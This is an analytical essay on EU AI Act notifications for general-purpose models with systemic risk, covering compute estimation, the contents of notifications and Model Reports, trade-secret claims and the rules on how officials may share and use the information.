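Suppose a company releases a flagship model and, three months later, a cheaper version that it trained separately with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The cheaper model is presumed to have systemic risk and should have its own entry on the list. If it qualifies as similarly safe, the company can release it without publishing a summary of its Model Report. An outsider counting the published summaries would then find only one model, although the list should include both.

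A reader could also wrongly conclude that a model is covered. Many developers publish "system cards" or "model cards" with safety test results, and did so before the Code existed. Such a document may look like a summarised Model Report even if the model does not have systemic risk under the Act.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates how much computation was used to train particular models. Of these sources, only its estimates relate directly to the legal presumption.

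Training compute is easy to estimate if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a conventional language model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. With 405 billion parameters, that gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. The model is therefore presumed to have systemic risk, although Meta has until August 2027 to comply and could argue that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones.

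Developers of leading models now rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the hardware. If a company used 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the training achieved 30% of that speed, the total is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP after 60 days but only 0.8 × 10^25 after 30. An outsider who doesn't know whether training took one month or two can't tell whether the model passed the 10^25 threshold. The Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model later, which outsiders usually know even less about.

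Published counts of models above 10^25 FLOP differ. In June 2025, Epoch said it had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were above the threshold. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* gives a count of 12 and attributes it to an Epoch report of April 2026, but another second-hand account, from May 2026, gives more than 30. A model's training compute doesn't shrink after release, so unless Epoch revised many estimates downwards, 12 must be a mistake or a count of a narrower group. "More than 30" is the safer figure, though it is probably too low by late 2026.

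Even a perfect count wouldn't match the official list, because it would not account for exceptions, designations below the threshold or the Commission's way of counting versions, and it would include models that never reached the EU market. Tech Jacks Solutions therefore goes too far in concluding that the organisations behind the 12 models now have the stricter duties.

### What the sources show together

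Combining the sources helps, because they tend to fail in different ways. Here is the evidence for the five developers whose safety frameworks the Future of Life Institute mentions:

| Developer | Signed the Code's safety chapter? | Other evidence of a model in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Told the Commission about its incidents; reported talks with the Commission about Claude Mythos |
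| Google | Yes | Published safety framework |
| Meta | No | Its own compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B |
| OpenAI | Yes | Filed an incident report with the Commission |
| xAI | Yes, and no other chapter | Published safety framework |

All five probably have at least one model in the class. The evidence for Google is weaker than the evidence for Meta, although Google signed the Code and Meta didn't. To tell whether Amazon, IBM, Microsoft or Mistral has one, an outsider would need a compute estimate or a Model Report summary for a particular model, because a signature alone isn't enough.

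Llama 3.1 405B qualifies as a model with systemic risk based on published figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 are strong candidates, because a model that is among the most advanced qualifies regardless of its training compute. According to Cornelißen, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to both and was testing them by 10 September. But ENISA's access doesn't show that either model was on the EU market, and on 11 September the Commission declined to say which versions were.

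A list built from the sources above would be least complete for Chinese developers. They hadn't signed the Code by February 2026, so outsiders depend mainly on compute estimates and whatever the companies choose to publish about their models. The list would be most complete for the American companies that already talk to the Commission.

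## What does a notification contain, and which parts do developers have reason to keep secret?

Outsiders have to estimate how much computation went into a model, but the Commission gets the figure from the developer. A notification contains little else. Article 52(1) requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For models above the compute threshold, the European Commission takes this to mean, in particular:

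- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations.

The provider presumably also has to identify itself and the model. But neither Article 52 nor the guidelines require a release date or a description of the model's design, training data, test results or safeguards. If the provider accepts the classification, the notification could fit on one page.

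Providers have to submit notifications through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists notifications separately from incident reports and from the Model Reports that signatories of the Code of Practice write. Those other documents contain most of what developers have good reason to protect, so an argument for keeping a Model Report secret doesn't automatically apply to a notification.

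### How providers estimate compute

Providers can estimate training compute with any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two methods that outsiders also use, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's size and training data.

The Commission illustrates the hardware method with a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can theoretically perform 989 trillion operations per second. If training achieves half of that rate, it uses about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

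Developers generally have to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice problems and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to write all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only taught its engineers something. If it trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, it can also leave out the compute used to train the parent.

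The compute figure in a notification can be far lower than the total compute the company used to develop the model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it to train a small one with 8 × 10^24. The small model is below the notification threshold, although it may have inherited much of the large one's ability. The company wouldn't have to notify the Commission about it unless the Commission regards it as a later version of the large model, as it might under its broad concept of a model.

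The 30% margin also makes the two significant figures less informative than they look. A reported 2.3 × 10^25 could stand for any value from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

The description of the method is probably more sensitive than the figure. A provider that used the hardware method would naturally explain how many chips it used, for how long and how efficiently. A provider that used the other method would give the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The guidelines don't specify how detailed the description must be, but they expect providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

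### Contesting the classification requires more information

The Commission strongly advises providers that contest the classification to describe anything that is relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training techniques, expected use of tools, and the amount of training data and how the developer processed it.

A notification can be one page or a detailed technical file, depending on whether the provider contests the classification. A provider with a secret method for training good models cheaply may prefer to accept the stricter duties, because arguing against them would mean revealing the method.

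### The longer documents

Article 53(1)(a) requires technical documentation, with contents listed in Annex XI of the Act, on the model's architecture, training process, data, compute and energy consumption. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) contains measures for the annex's first section, which applies to all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter covers the second section, which applies to models with systemic risk. For these models, signatories must be able to supply detailed descriptions of the architecture, the model evaluations and the safety measures.

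Providers write this documentation and keep it up to date, but they hand it over only if the AI Office requests it. Under the Code, they record the contents of the first section in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. A request has to state its legal basis and purpose, and it can cover only the items that the authority strictly needs. The level of detail depends on who receives the information:

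| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | A range | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
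| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The Code thus treats exact compute as sensitive even between authorities, but the energy figure in the last row can be used to estimate it. If a model takes 35 million chip-hours to train and each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, training uses about 49,000 megawatt-hours. A national authority that receives this figure and knows the type of chip can estimate the chip-hours, and from them get a fairly good estimate of compute.

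The same problem arises with model size. National authorities see only a range for the number of parameters, but they can also receive the compute for a benchmark task to two significant figures. If generating 100,000 tokens takes 5.1 × 10^17 operations, each token takes 5.1 × 10^12. At about two operations per parameter, a conventional model would have roughly 2.5 trillion parameters. This is probably unintended, but giving only a range for one number protects little if related numbers are reported more precisely.

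**The Model Report.** This is the most revealing of the documents. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it has to include:

- a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method and data, and its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message)
- the developer's detailed reasons for considering the risks acceptable
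- all evaluation results that are relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- the security measures that protect the model
- a high-level description of how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months.

Signatories must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except for any that national security laws require. The report is due by the time they release the model, or up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim version and the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. For their most capable models, they normally have to provide an update at least every six months.

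The documents also arrive at different times. A developer may notify the Commission before training starts. The developer then has four weeks to confirm its safety and security framework, which must in any case be ready two weeks before release. The framework includes the company's estimates of when it will build a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of its existing ones. So the Commission may learn about a company's long-term plans from the framework, while the notification concerns only the next model.

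Developers that didn't sign the safety and security chapter don't have to write a Model Report in this form, but they must explain to the AI Office how they comply by other means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the Code's, and warn that they may receive more requests for information.

### What counts as a trade secret

Under the Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been protected by reasonable steps to keep it secret. Article 2(1) treats information as secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it. Marking a document "confidential" only helps to show that the company has taken reasonable steps. The directive also allows others to discover the same information independently or work it out by studying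 a product on the market, so a rival that estimates a model's size from how fast it responds does not misappropriate a trade secret.

A combination of techniques can be a trade secret even if every developer knows the individual techniques, for example when a particular combination of common methods for filtering training data works unusually well.

Article 52(6) also protects "confidential business information", so a developer whose information fails the trade-secret test may still be able to argue for confidentiality. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), a dispute about publishing a cartel decision, the EU's General Court applied a similar test to information covered by professional secrecy. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest that disclosure would harm must objectively deserve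 protection. The directive's definition of a trade secret doesn't include this last requirement, which matters when a company wants to hide something embarrassing or possibly illegal.

### Applying the test to each item

The name of a model on sale isn't secret, and neither is its release date, though a planned release date can be a trade secret until the day of the release. It is less clear whether the model's classification as one with systemic risk is secret, but in a July 2025 statement the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models to which the stricter duties apply.

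The exact amount of training compute probably qualifies if the developer has kept it secret. OpenAI left GPT-4's architecture, size, training compute and dataset out of its 2023 technical report, citing the competitive landscape and safety. Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B can't qualify, because Meta published it. Everybody assumes that the largest developers have models above 10^25 FLOP, so that fact is hardly a secret.

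**Architecture.** Developers have no reason to keep the general type secret. Almost all large language models use the same basic design, the transformer, and under the Code, developers give a short description of the architecture even to companies that build on their models. Developers do have reason to keep a design change secret if it makes training much cheaper, at least until somebody else publishes it. If the developer has released the model's weights, the architecture and number of parameters are public, though the training method may not be.

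The broad categories of training data, such as web pages or licensed datasets, aren't confidential because developers must publish them in the training-content summary. The precise mixture, the filtering methods and the prices in licence agreements probably are. It is harder to say whether the sources are confidential if a developer obtained material illegally.

**Evaluation results.** Developers advertise good benchmark scores, so these aren't secret. They usually keep bad safety test results secret, but it's doubtful whether those results have commercial value *because* they are secret. Hiding a bad result may protect sales, and a developer could argue that this is enough, but a rival could use the result only to advertise against the company. There is a stronger case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on leaked questions and make the test worthless.

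The existence of safeguards is normally public. Details such as the point at which a filter blocks a request, or which attacks still get through, are secret, and the developer has paid to find them out. But the best reason for protecting these details is public safety, and trade-secret law doesn't fit that purpose well. It isn't the only protection, because the Commission's guidelines also commit it to protecting "public safety and security".

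The existence of an unreleased model has the strongest claim to confidentiality of anything in a notification, because rivals can use the information immediately and the developer may have told only its own staff and a few suppliers. The claim disappears if the company announces the model or the press reports on it, as happened with Claude Mythos. Details such as the release date or the size of the training run can still be secret after that.

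### What one compute figure reveals

Suppose a rival learns that a company's new model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A reasonable assumption for an H100-class chip is that it sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 40% of its peak speed. The training then took:

5 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 35 million chip-hours

Training takes 29 days with 50,000 chips and costs about $70 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If the chips reach 50% of peak speed, as in the Commission's example, the cost falls to about $56 million. The 30% margin in the original estimate has a larger effect, giving a range of about $50 million to $90 million.

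The rival can also use the formula for conventional language models, in which training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. The product of parameters and tokens would then be about 8.3 × 10^24. That fits a model with 560 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or one with 280 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion, and the compute figure alone doesn't show which is right. Even the product is uncertain, because the figure includes later training stages, to which the formula may not apply.

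The rival could have estimated much of this anyway. It knows what chips cost and roughly how many the company has, because chip purchases and large data centres are hard to hide. It can also test the model, measure its speed and look at its price. If these clues had given it a range from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the notified figure would narrow that range from fivefold to less than twofold.

The most valuable information comes from comparing a model's compute with its quality. If the rival needed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for an equally good model, it learns that somebody has done it with a third of the compute. It doesn't learn how, but it can assign researchers to look for the saving and perhaps delay its next training run. A company that is ahead because of better methods therefore has more to lose from disclosure than one that is ahead because it bought more chips.

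The Chinese developer DeepSeek published this kind of calculation for its own V3 model in December 2024. It reported that the final training took 2.8 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour came to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A month later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, which many commentators attributed to the apparently low cost of DeepSeek's models. So investors can care a great deal about a cost figure, but these losses fell on a chip supplier, and DeepSeek seems to have benefited from the attention.

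The training compute figure is more sensitive before training starts, when rivals could use it to learn the approximate size of the next model and guess when it will come out. Two years after release, it is mostly of historical interest. EU courts generally presume that commercial information more than five years old is no longer confidential, and five years seems longer than training compute needs.

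### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

The argument that disclosure would help rivals is convincing for training methods. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on experiments, and if regulators published the results, competitors would get them for free. Companies would then have less reason to invest in such experiments.

The best reply to the case for secrecy is that a rule requiring every company to disclose harms each one less than voluntary disclosure would, because each also gets to read about its rivals. For a figure such as compute, the gains and losses could roughly cancel out. But the company with the best methods would still lose on balance, and developers outside the EU market could read the disclosures without making any. The argument is stronger for a rounded compute figure than for an exact one, and it fails for training methods. Publishing a list of names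 can be justified without it.

A notification can reveal a developer's launch plans, and a rival that knows a model is coming can bring its own release forward or cut prices before customers sign contracts. The notification can still serve its purpose if it stays secret until release, since recital 112, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, describes the information as valuable for the AI Office "to anticipate the placing on the market" of models.

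Developers have a strong reason to keep an unreleased model's existence and release date secret, but only until the model goes on sale. The plans for the next six months in a developer's Model Report remain sensitive after that, and regular updates keep replacing old plans with new ones. A notification for a released model contains no such plans unless the provider included them in its arguments against classification.

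Parts of the Model Report could help people steal or misuse a model. The report explains how the company protects the model's weights, which are worth stealing if the model is a leading one. It also describes the limitations of the safeguards, which would help anyone trying to get around them. The random samples of test results could also be dangerous if they came from a test of whether a model can help to build weapons.

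Security experts have long argued that a system shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works, and outside scrutiny helps to find mistakes. These are reasons to publish the general design, but not the list of attacks that still work, which only the developer, the regulator and attackers have a use for. The Code reflects this distinction by letting companies remove from their public summaries anything that would undermine their safeguards.

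None of this applies to the compute figure, which doesn't help anyone break into a data centre. A detailed description of the hardware might help if it included locations, but providers can explain an estimate without giving them.

**Copyright lawsuits.** Authors, publishers and artists could use information about training data in court. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. A developer therefore has a strong financial reason not to disclose where its data came from, and a regulator's file would be a convenient source of evidence for claimants.

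Developers have a real interest in hiding information that could be used against them in court, but the law gives it little weight. In the *Bank Austria* judgment, the court found that a company fined for a cartel has no interest worthy of protection in hiding the details of its infringement, partly because the victims need them to assert their rights. A developer could reply that, unlike the bank, it hasn't been found guilty of anything. Recital 107 of the AI Act weakens this reply, because it lists helping copyright holders enforce their rights as a purpose of the public summary of training content. Lawmakers who wanted copyright holders to have some of this information can hardly have seen its usefulness in court as a reason to hide all of it.

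Still, the summary doesn't have to be technically detailed, and a developer that licensed its data legally can have good reasons to hide which publishers it paid and how much. The notification mostly doesn't matter here either, because only a provider that contests its classification might describe its data there.

Companies had several opportunities to present such reasons in the consultations on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, a consultation between July and September 2024 drew over 430 responses from a wide range of stakeholders. That total doesn't show how many respondents objected to disclosure or why. A second consultation, on the guidelines, ran for a month in the spring of 2025.

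When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could chill the development and deployment of models in Europe. He didn't say which requirements he meant, but he probably wasn't referring to the notification itself, because the Code doesn't govern it. Google's decision to sign anyway suggests that it thought the protections were tolerable or the alternatives were worse.

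### Would developers tell the regulator less?

Another argument for secrecy is that it may help regulators learn more. If developers expect the public to read what they submit, they may write less or have lawyers remove the informative parts, and then the public wouldn't learn much either.

Aviation provides the best-known evidence that confidentiality encourages candour. Since 1976, NASA has collected around two million confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes and near misses in the United States. The aviation regulator funds the system but let NASA run it, because it expected people to be more open with an organisation that couldn't punish them. The regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report. NASA publishes many of the reports after removing the names, so candour doesn't require total secrecy. And because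 the scheme also protects people from penalties, we can't tell from its success how much confidentiality contributes by itself.

The American nuclear industry has used both approaches for decades. Operators must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which publishes the reports. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body founded after the Three Mile Island accident, keeps its detailed evaluations of plants confidential. It seems sensible to publish the facts that operators must report and keep frank criticism private, though nobody has tested how the industry would do without this division.

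*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) examines a 1989 change in American law that required regulators to publish their enforcement orders against banks. Afterwards regulators issued more orders and acted sooner, but they also relied more on publicly visible signals and used more boilerplate language. The study covers what regulators wrote rather than what banks told them, so it supports only indirectly the worry that publication would make developers less candid. It does suggest that people write differently when their writing will be published, and that publication can make regulators more active.

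These cases suggest that candour matters most where a company has to volunteer doubts about its own work. A Model Report contains many such doubts, because the developer has to explain uncertainties, the limitations of its safeguards and what would invalidate its reasons for releasing the model. A company can technically satisfy many of these requirements with vague sentences, and an official may not notice what is missing.

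A compute figure leaves much less room for this. The Commission can ask for the records behind it, compare it with the energy consumption, and fine a provider that supplies incorrect information in response to a formal request. A developer could still choose the low end of the 30% margin, particularly near the threshold, but it would be tempted to do so whether or not anyone publishes the figure.

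The only direct evidence from AI regulation is a remark by an AI Office official. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported on 24 March that, according to the official, some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information. This is one person's impression, and the official was also arguing that companies should do more. Larger providers might be more hesitant because they have more secrets to protect, or only because they have more lawyers.

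Fear of publication can explain only part of the companies' hesitation, because officials already had a legal duty to keep confidential information secret. The official also mentioned the mandatory summary of training data. Developers have to make that summary public, so leaks from the regulator can't be why a developer is reluctant to publish it. The simplest explanation for why companies could wait is that the Commission had no power to impose fines at the time.

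## What may officials do with the information once they hold it?

Officials may use a notification to supervise the developer and may share it with a limited number of people who need it for that work. They may not publish the secrets in it or discuss them with outsiders. These limits come from two overlapping rules, one in the EU's treaties and one in the AI Act.

### Professional secrecy

Article 339 TFEU forbids EU officials, other staff and members of committees from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The duty continues after people leave their jobs, which matters for the AI Office because its technical staff could easily find work at an AI company. Under the EU's Staff Regulations, officials must tell the Commission about any job they intend to take in the two years after leaving,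 and the Commission can forbid one that conflicts with its interests.

The Commission can be liable for breaking its duty of confidentiality. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about his employer's anti-competitive practices. The Commission later handed copies to the company, which worked out who the informant was, and Swiss courts convicted him of economic espionage. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half of his losses because he had also been careless. An AI developer could sue on the same basis if an official leaked its compute figure, but would find it much harder to prove its losses.

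### What Article 78 adds

Article 78(1) of the AI Act binds the Commission, the national authorities that supervise AI products, the private bodies that certify them, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. So a contractor who tests a model must also keep its secrets. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a summary from a German occupational-safety body, lists Article 78 among the provisions that took effect early, together with the chapter on general-purpose models. Article 78 has therefore protected notifications since the first ones were due in August 2025.

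Officials must protect more than trade secrets. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page also lists the effective implementation of the Act, public and national security, the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. The Commission can therefore keep part of a notification secret even if the developer does not object to its release, for example because publishing it would reveal an investigation.

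Article 78(1) doesn't protect trade secrets in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. Under Article 5, courts must reject a trade-secret claim if somebody disclosed the secret to exercise freedom of expression, to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, or to protect another legitimate interest that the law recognises. The same applies if workers disclosed the secret to their representatives because the representatives needed to know it.

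This exception fits journalists and employees better than regulators. Suppose an AI Office official reads in a Model Report that a developer has hidden a serious incident. Telling a newspaper might count as revealing wrongdoing, in which case Article 78(1) wouldn't protect the developer's trade secret. But the official would be taking a considerable legal risk, because Article 339 has no such exception and the Staff Regulations don't mention the press. The Regulations protect officials who report illegal activity to their superiors, to the EU's anti-fraud office or, if that doesn't help, to certain other EU institutions.

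Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

It isn't obvious when the Commission stops needing a notification. It needs the document at least as long as the model belongs on the list. After that, it could argue that it might still need the document to prove an infringement. Article 10 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives it five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten, plus any time the case spends in court. The deletion rule could therefore let the Commission keep a notification for longer than the model is in use.

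Article 78(3) restricts the disclosure of information about AI systems that police, border and asylum authorities use, so it will rarely matter for a notification. Article 78(4) is more important because it preserves authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, as well as duties to provide information under national criminal law. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could warn the public, though presumably without revealing more secrets than the warning requires.

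Articles 53(7) and 55(3) state expressly that Article 78 applies to anything obtained under those articles, including trade secrets. Article 52 has no such provision. The omission is weak evidence that lawmakers wanted notifications to have less protection, because Article 78(1) covers all information that officials obtain in carrying out their tasks, and receiving notifications is one of those tasks. Article 339 would apply in any case. The drafters probably saw no need for a reference to Article 78 because Article 52(6) has its own confidentiality clause for the list.

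### Who else can read a notification?

A notification goes to the AI Office, but under Article 3(47) every reference in the Act to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). So the Act doesn't clearly stop the AI Office from showing a notification to colleagues elsewhere in the Commission who review mergers or subsidies.

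Those colleagues would have the same duty of secrecy, but a developer may worry more about how the Commission uses the information than about leaks. The developer's best argument against other uses is that Article 78(2) ties data to the purpose for which officials obtained it. Competition law has an explicit rule on this. In *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't use information from an inspection for purposes it hadn't stated, but can open a new investigation to check something it found by chance. If the same rule applied here, the merger department couldn't cite a notification as evidence, but it could ask the developer for the same facts.

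According to the European Commission, the scientific panel's 60 experts advise the AI Office on matters including how to classify models. They aren't Commission staff, and most of them presumably have other jobs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) therefore requires each of them to sign a declaration of confidentiality and comply with Article 339. The Commission can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules.

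Articles 15 to 17 of that regulation contain the procedure by which panel members can see a developer's information:

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur, the expert in charge of a particular task, who can have two contributors.
2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members if it is full, must authorise the rapporteur to ask for information.
3. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary.
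4. The AI Office has two weeks to assess the request, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the developer.
5. Before seeing the answer, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how the experts will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

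Only the rapporteur and the contributors can see the material, through a secure channel and for a limited time. The panel can prompt the Commission to designate a model by issuing a qualified alert, which takes 31 votes when the panel is full. No more than three members can have seen the documents obtained in this way, so at least 28 of those voting in favour would have to rely on their colleagues' account, which may have to leave out the details.

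The procedure also doesn't quite fit notifications, because it covers information that the Commission requests from a developer on the panel's behalf, and the Commission already has the notification. The AI Office could ask the developer for facts the Office already has, which would serve little purpose, or it could show the rapporteur the notification under the general duty of secrecy. The regulation doesn't mention the second option. If it is lawful, the AI Office can skip the vote and the written safeguards, and the developer may never know that someone outside the Commission has read its notification.

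The panel publishes its opinions, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". It might therefore publish only part of an opinion on a contested classification, or none of it.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model. These experts may receive far more than a notification contains, because under Regulation 2026/1755 the Commission can demand the source code, the weights and anything else the developer's own employees can access. The Commission must check experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and it can end an appointment if their security becomes inadequate. Experts must also comply with the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act and Article 339 TFEU.

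The developer can object to an evaluator, but the regulation mentions only objections based on the criteria in Article 92 of the Act, which concern expertise, independence and diligence. Security isn't one of those criteria, although a developer would probably object to poor security anyway.

The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn which weaknesses the Commission was looking for and prepare its answers. But access logs are one of the main ways to trace a leak, and without them a developer would find it hard to prove that an evaluator had copied something they shouldn't have. The regulation allows the measure only "to the extent necessary", so the Commission might let an independent third party keep the logs.

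National authorities supervise most AI systems but not general-purpose models, according to the European Commission, so they have no automatic right to see notifications. Under Article 75(3) as worded before the July 2026 amendments, reproduced on the unofficial page *Article 75*, a national authority investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office for information about the model inside if it cannot get what it needs itself. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The national authority must then keep the information confidential under Article 78.

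This will seldom lead officials to share a notification. Knowing that a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train doesn't help anyone decide whether a recruitment tool breaks the law. The rules for high-risk systems also don't start to apply until December 2027, so authorities have little reason to ask before then.

If a notification did reach a national authority, officials' duty of secrecy might not be enough to protect the developer. In *SEP v Commission* (1994), a Dutch electricity company refused to give the Commission its gas contract with the Norwegian supplier Statoil. The Commission would have sent a copy to the Dutch authorities, and the Dutch state part-owned Statoil's rival Gasunie. The Court of Justice recognised that officials who help to run a state company can't ignore what they have read in another role. According to the extract on the legal database Lexploria, the Commission must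 give the company a chance to go to court before passing on such a document.

Governments have stakes in AI companies too. France's public investment bank, for example, has invested in Mistral AI. An American developer could use *SEP* to argue that its training plans shouldn't go to French officials without a hearing, but it would have to show that those officials have some influence on the investment.

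A national authority also can't simply use the information for another purpose. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities couldn't use information from the Commission's competition files as evidence in their own proceedings, but that they could take it into account when deciding whether to open an investigation.

**Foreign regulators.** Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary, comply with the relevant international and trade agreements, and be covered by a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The article doesn't require the developer's consent or require the Commission to tell the developer. In competition cases, by contrast, the Commission normally needs a company's permission before giving its confidential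 documents to a foreign authority, although an agreement with Switzerland allows the Commission to do so without permission under certain conditions.

It is unclear which foreign bodies qualify. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the British government, would be an obvious partner, but it may not be a "regulatory authority" because it has no power to regulate AI companies. The term may have a broader meaning here, and the Commission could also ask developers for permission to share their information. Many already give the institute access to their models, so they might well agree.

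### When a notification ends up in another company's file

A developer's notification can also reach a competitor's lawyers. For example, the Commission might want to fine company B for ignoring the duties for models with systemic risk. If B replies that its model was never among the most advanced, the Commission might use company A's notification to show that the two models are comparable. The notification would then be evidence against B, and B's lawyers may be able to see it because B has a right to defend itself.

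EU courts dealt with the conflict between business secrets and the right of defence in competition cases long before the AI Act. According to a headnote on Lexploria, business secrets can't justify refusing to disclose even a redacted version of evidence that a company might use in its defence. The headnotes of a 1995 soda-ash case on the legal database BAILII add that the Commission may not decide on its own which documents would help the defence.

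Regulation 2026/1755 is meant to satisfy both sides. Once the Commission has sent B its preliminary findings, B can ask for access to the file. B receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. The entire unredacted file goes to a small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who work for B. They may not show the documents to B or use them for anything except the case and related proceedings. The Commission can also require them to read the most sensitive documents on its premises.

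A confidentiality ring is a limited group of people allowed to see confidential information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites *RegioJet*, in which the Court of Justice recognised that national courts may use such rings, as a model for disclosing trade secrets to authorities without making them public. The post also relies on Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive, but that article concerns lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. The relevant rules for the AI Office are Article 78 and the regulation.

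A ring works well if its members have no other use for what they read. Such members are easier to find among lawyers than among technical experts, because few people can judge whether a compute estimate is plausible, and many of them work for AI companies or hope to. The regulation doesn't forbid a member of the ring from joining B or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the following three years, but the member and B must both tell the Commission, and the member must give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the ring if the likely harm to A outweighs the document's importance for B's defence.

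A company can influence what others see of its information by claiming confidentiality. The Commission can set a deadline for the company to justify its claim for each document or passage, supply a version with the secrets blacked out, and briefly describe what it removed. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A company that marks every page "confidential" without explaining why could therefore lose protection for the few pages that deserve it.

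These rules may not cover the notification. Article 9(1) of the regulation protects information that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings", but A sent its notification under Article 52, perhaps long before the case against B began. Other paragraphs refer more broadly to documents in the Commission's file. The Commission will probably apply the same procedure to the notification anyway, and if it doesn't, A could rely on Article 78.

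A redacted document can still reveal what the redactions are supposed to hide. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 December 1985* (1985), which concerned the chemicals company AKZO, replaced AKZO's 1984 sales of organic peroxides with dots. But it also gave AKZO's estimate of the 1981 world market, 900 million guilders, and said that AKZO's group held just over a third of it. A reader could work out that the group's sales were a little over 300 million guilders in 1981. A developer that wants to hide its training compute would also need to black out the number of chips and the length of the training run.

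### When the Commission wants to publish something a company calls secret

The AKZO dispute also produced the rule that a company must have a chance to go to court before the Commission discloses information the company claims is confidential. ECS, a small British producer of flour additives, had complained to the Commission that AKZO was trying to drive it out of the market with low prices. Stuart recounts in *Akzo Chemie BV and Akzo Chemie UK Ltd. v. Commission* that, during the investigation, the Commission gave ECS some documents that AKZO had marked as confidential and told AKZO four days later. By then, a judgment in AKZO's favour could not make the documents secret again.

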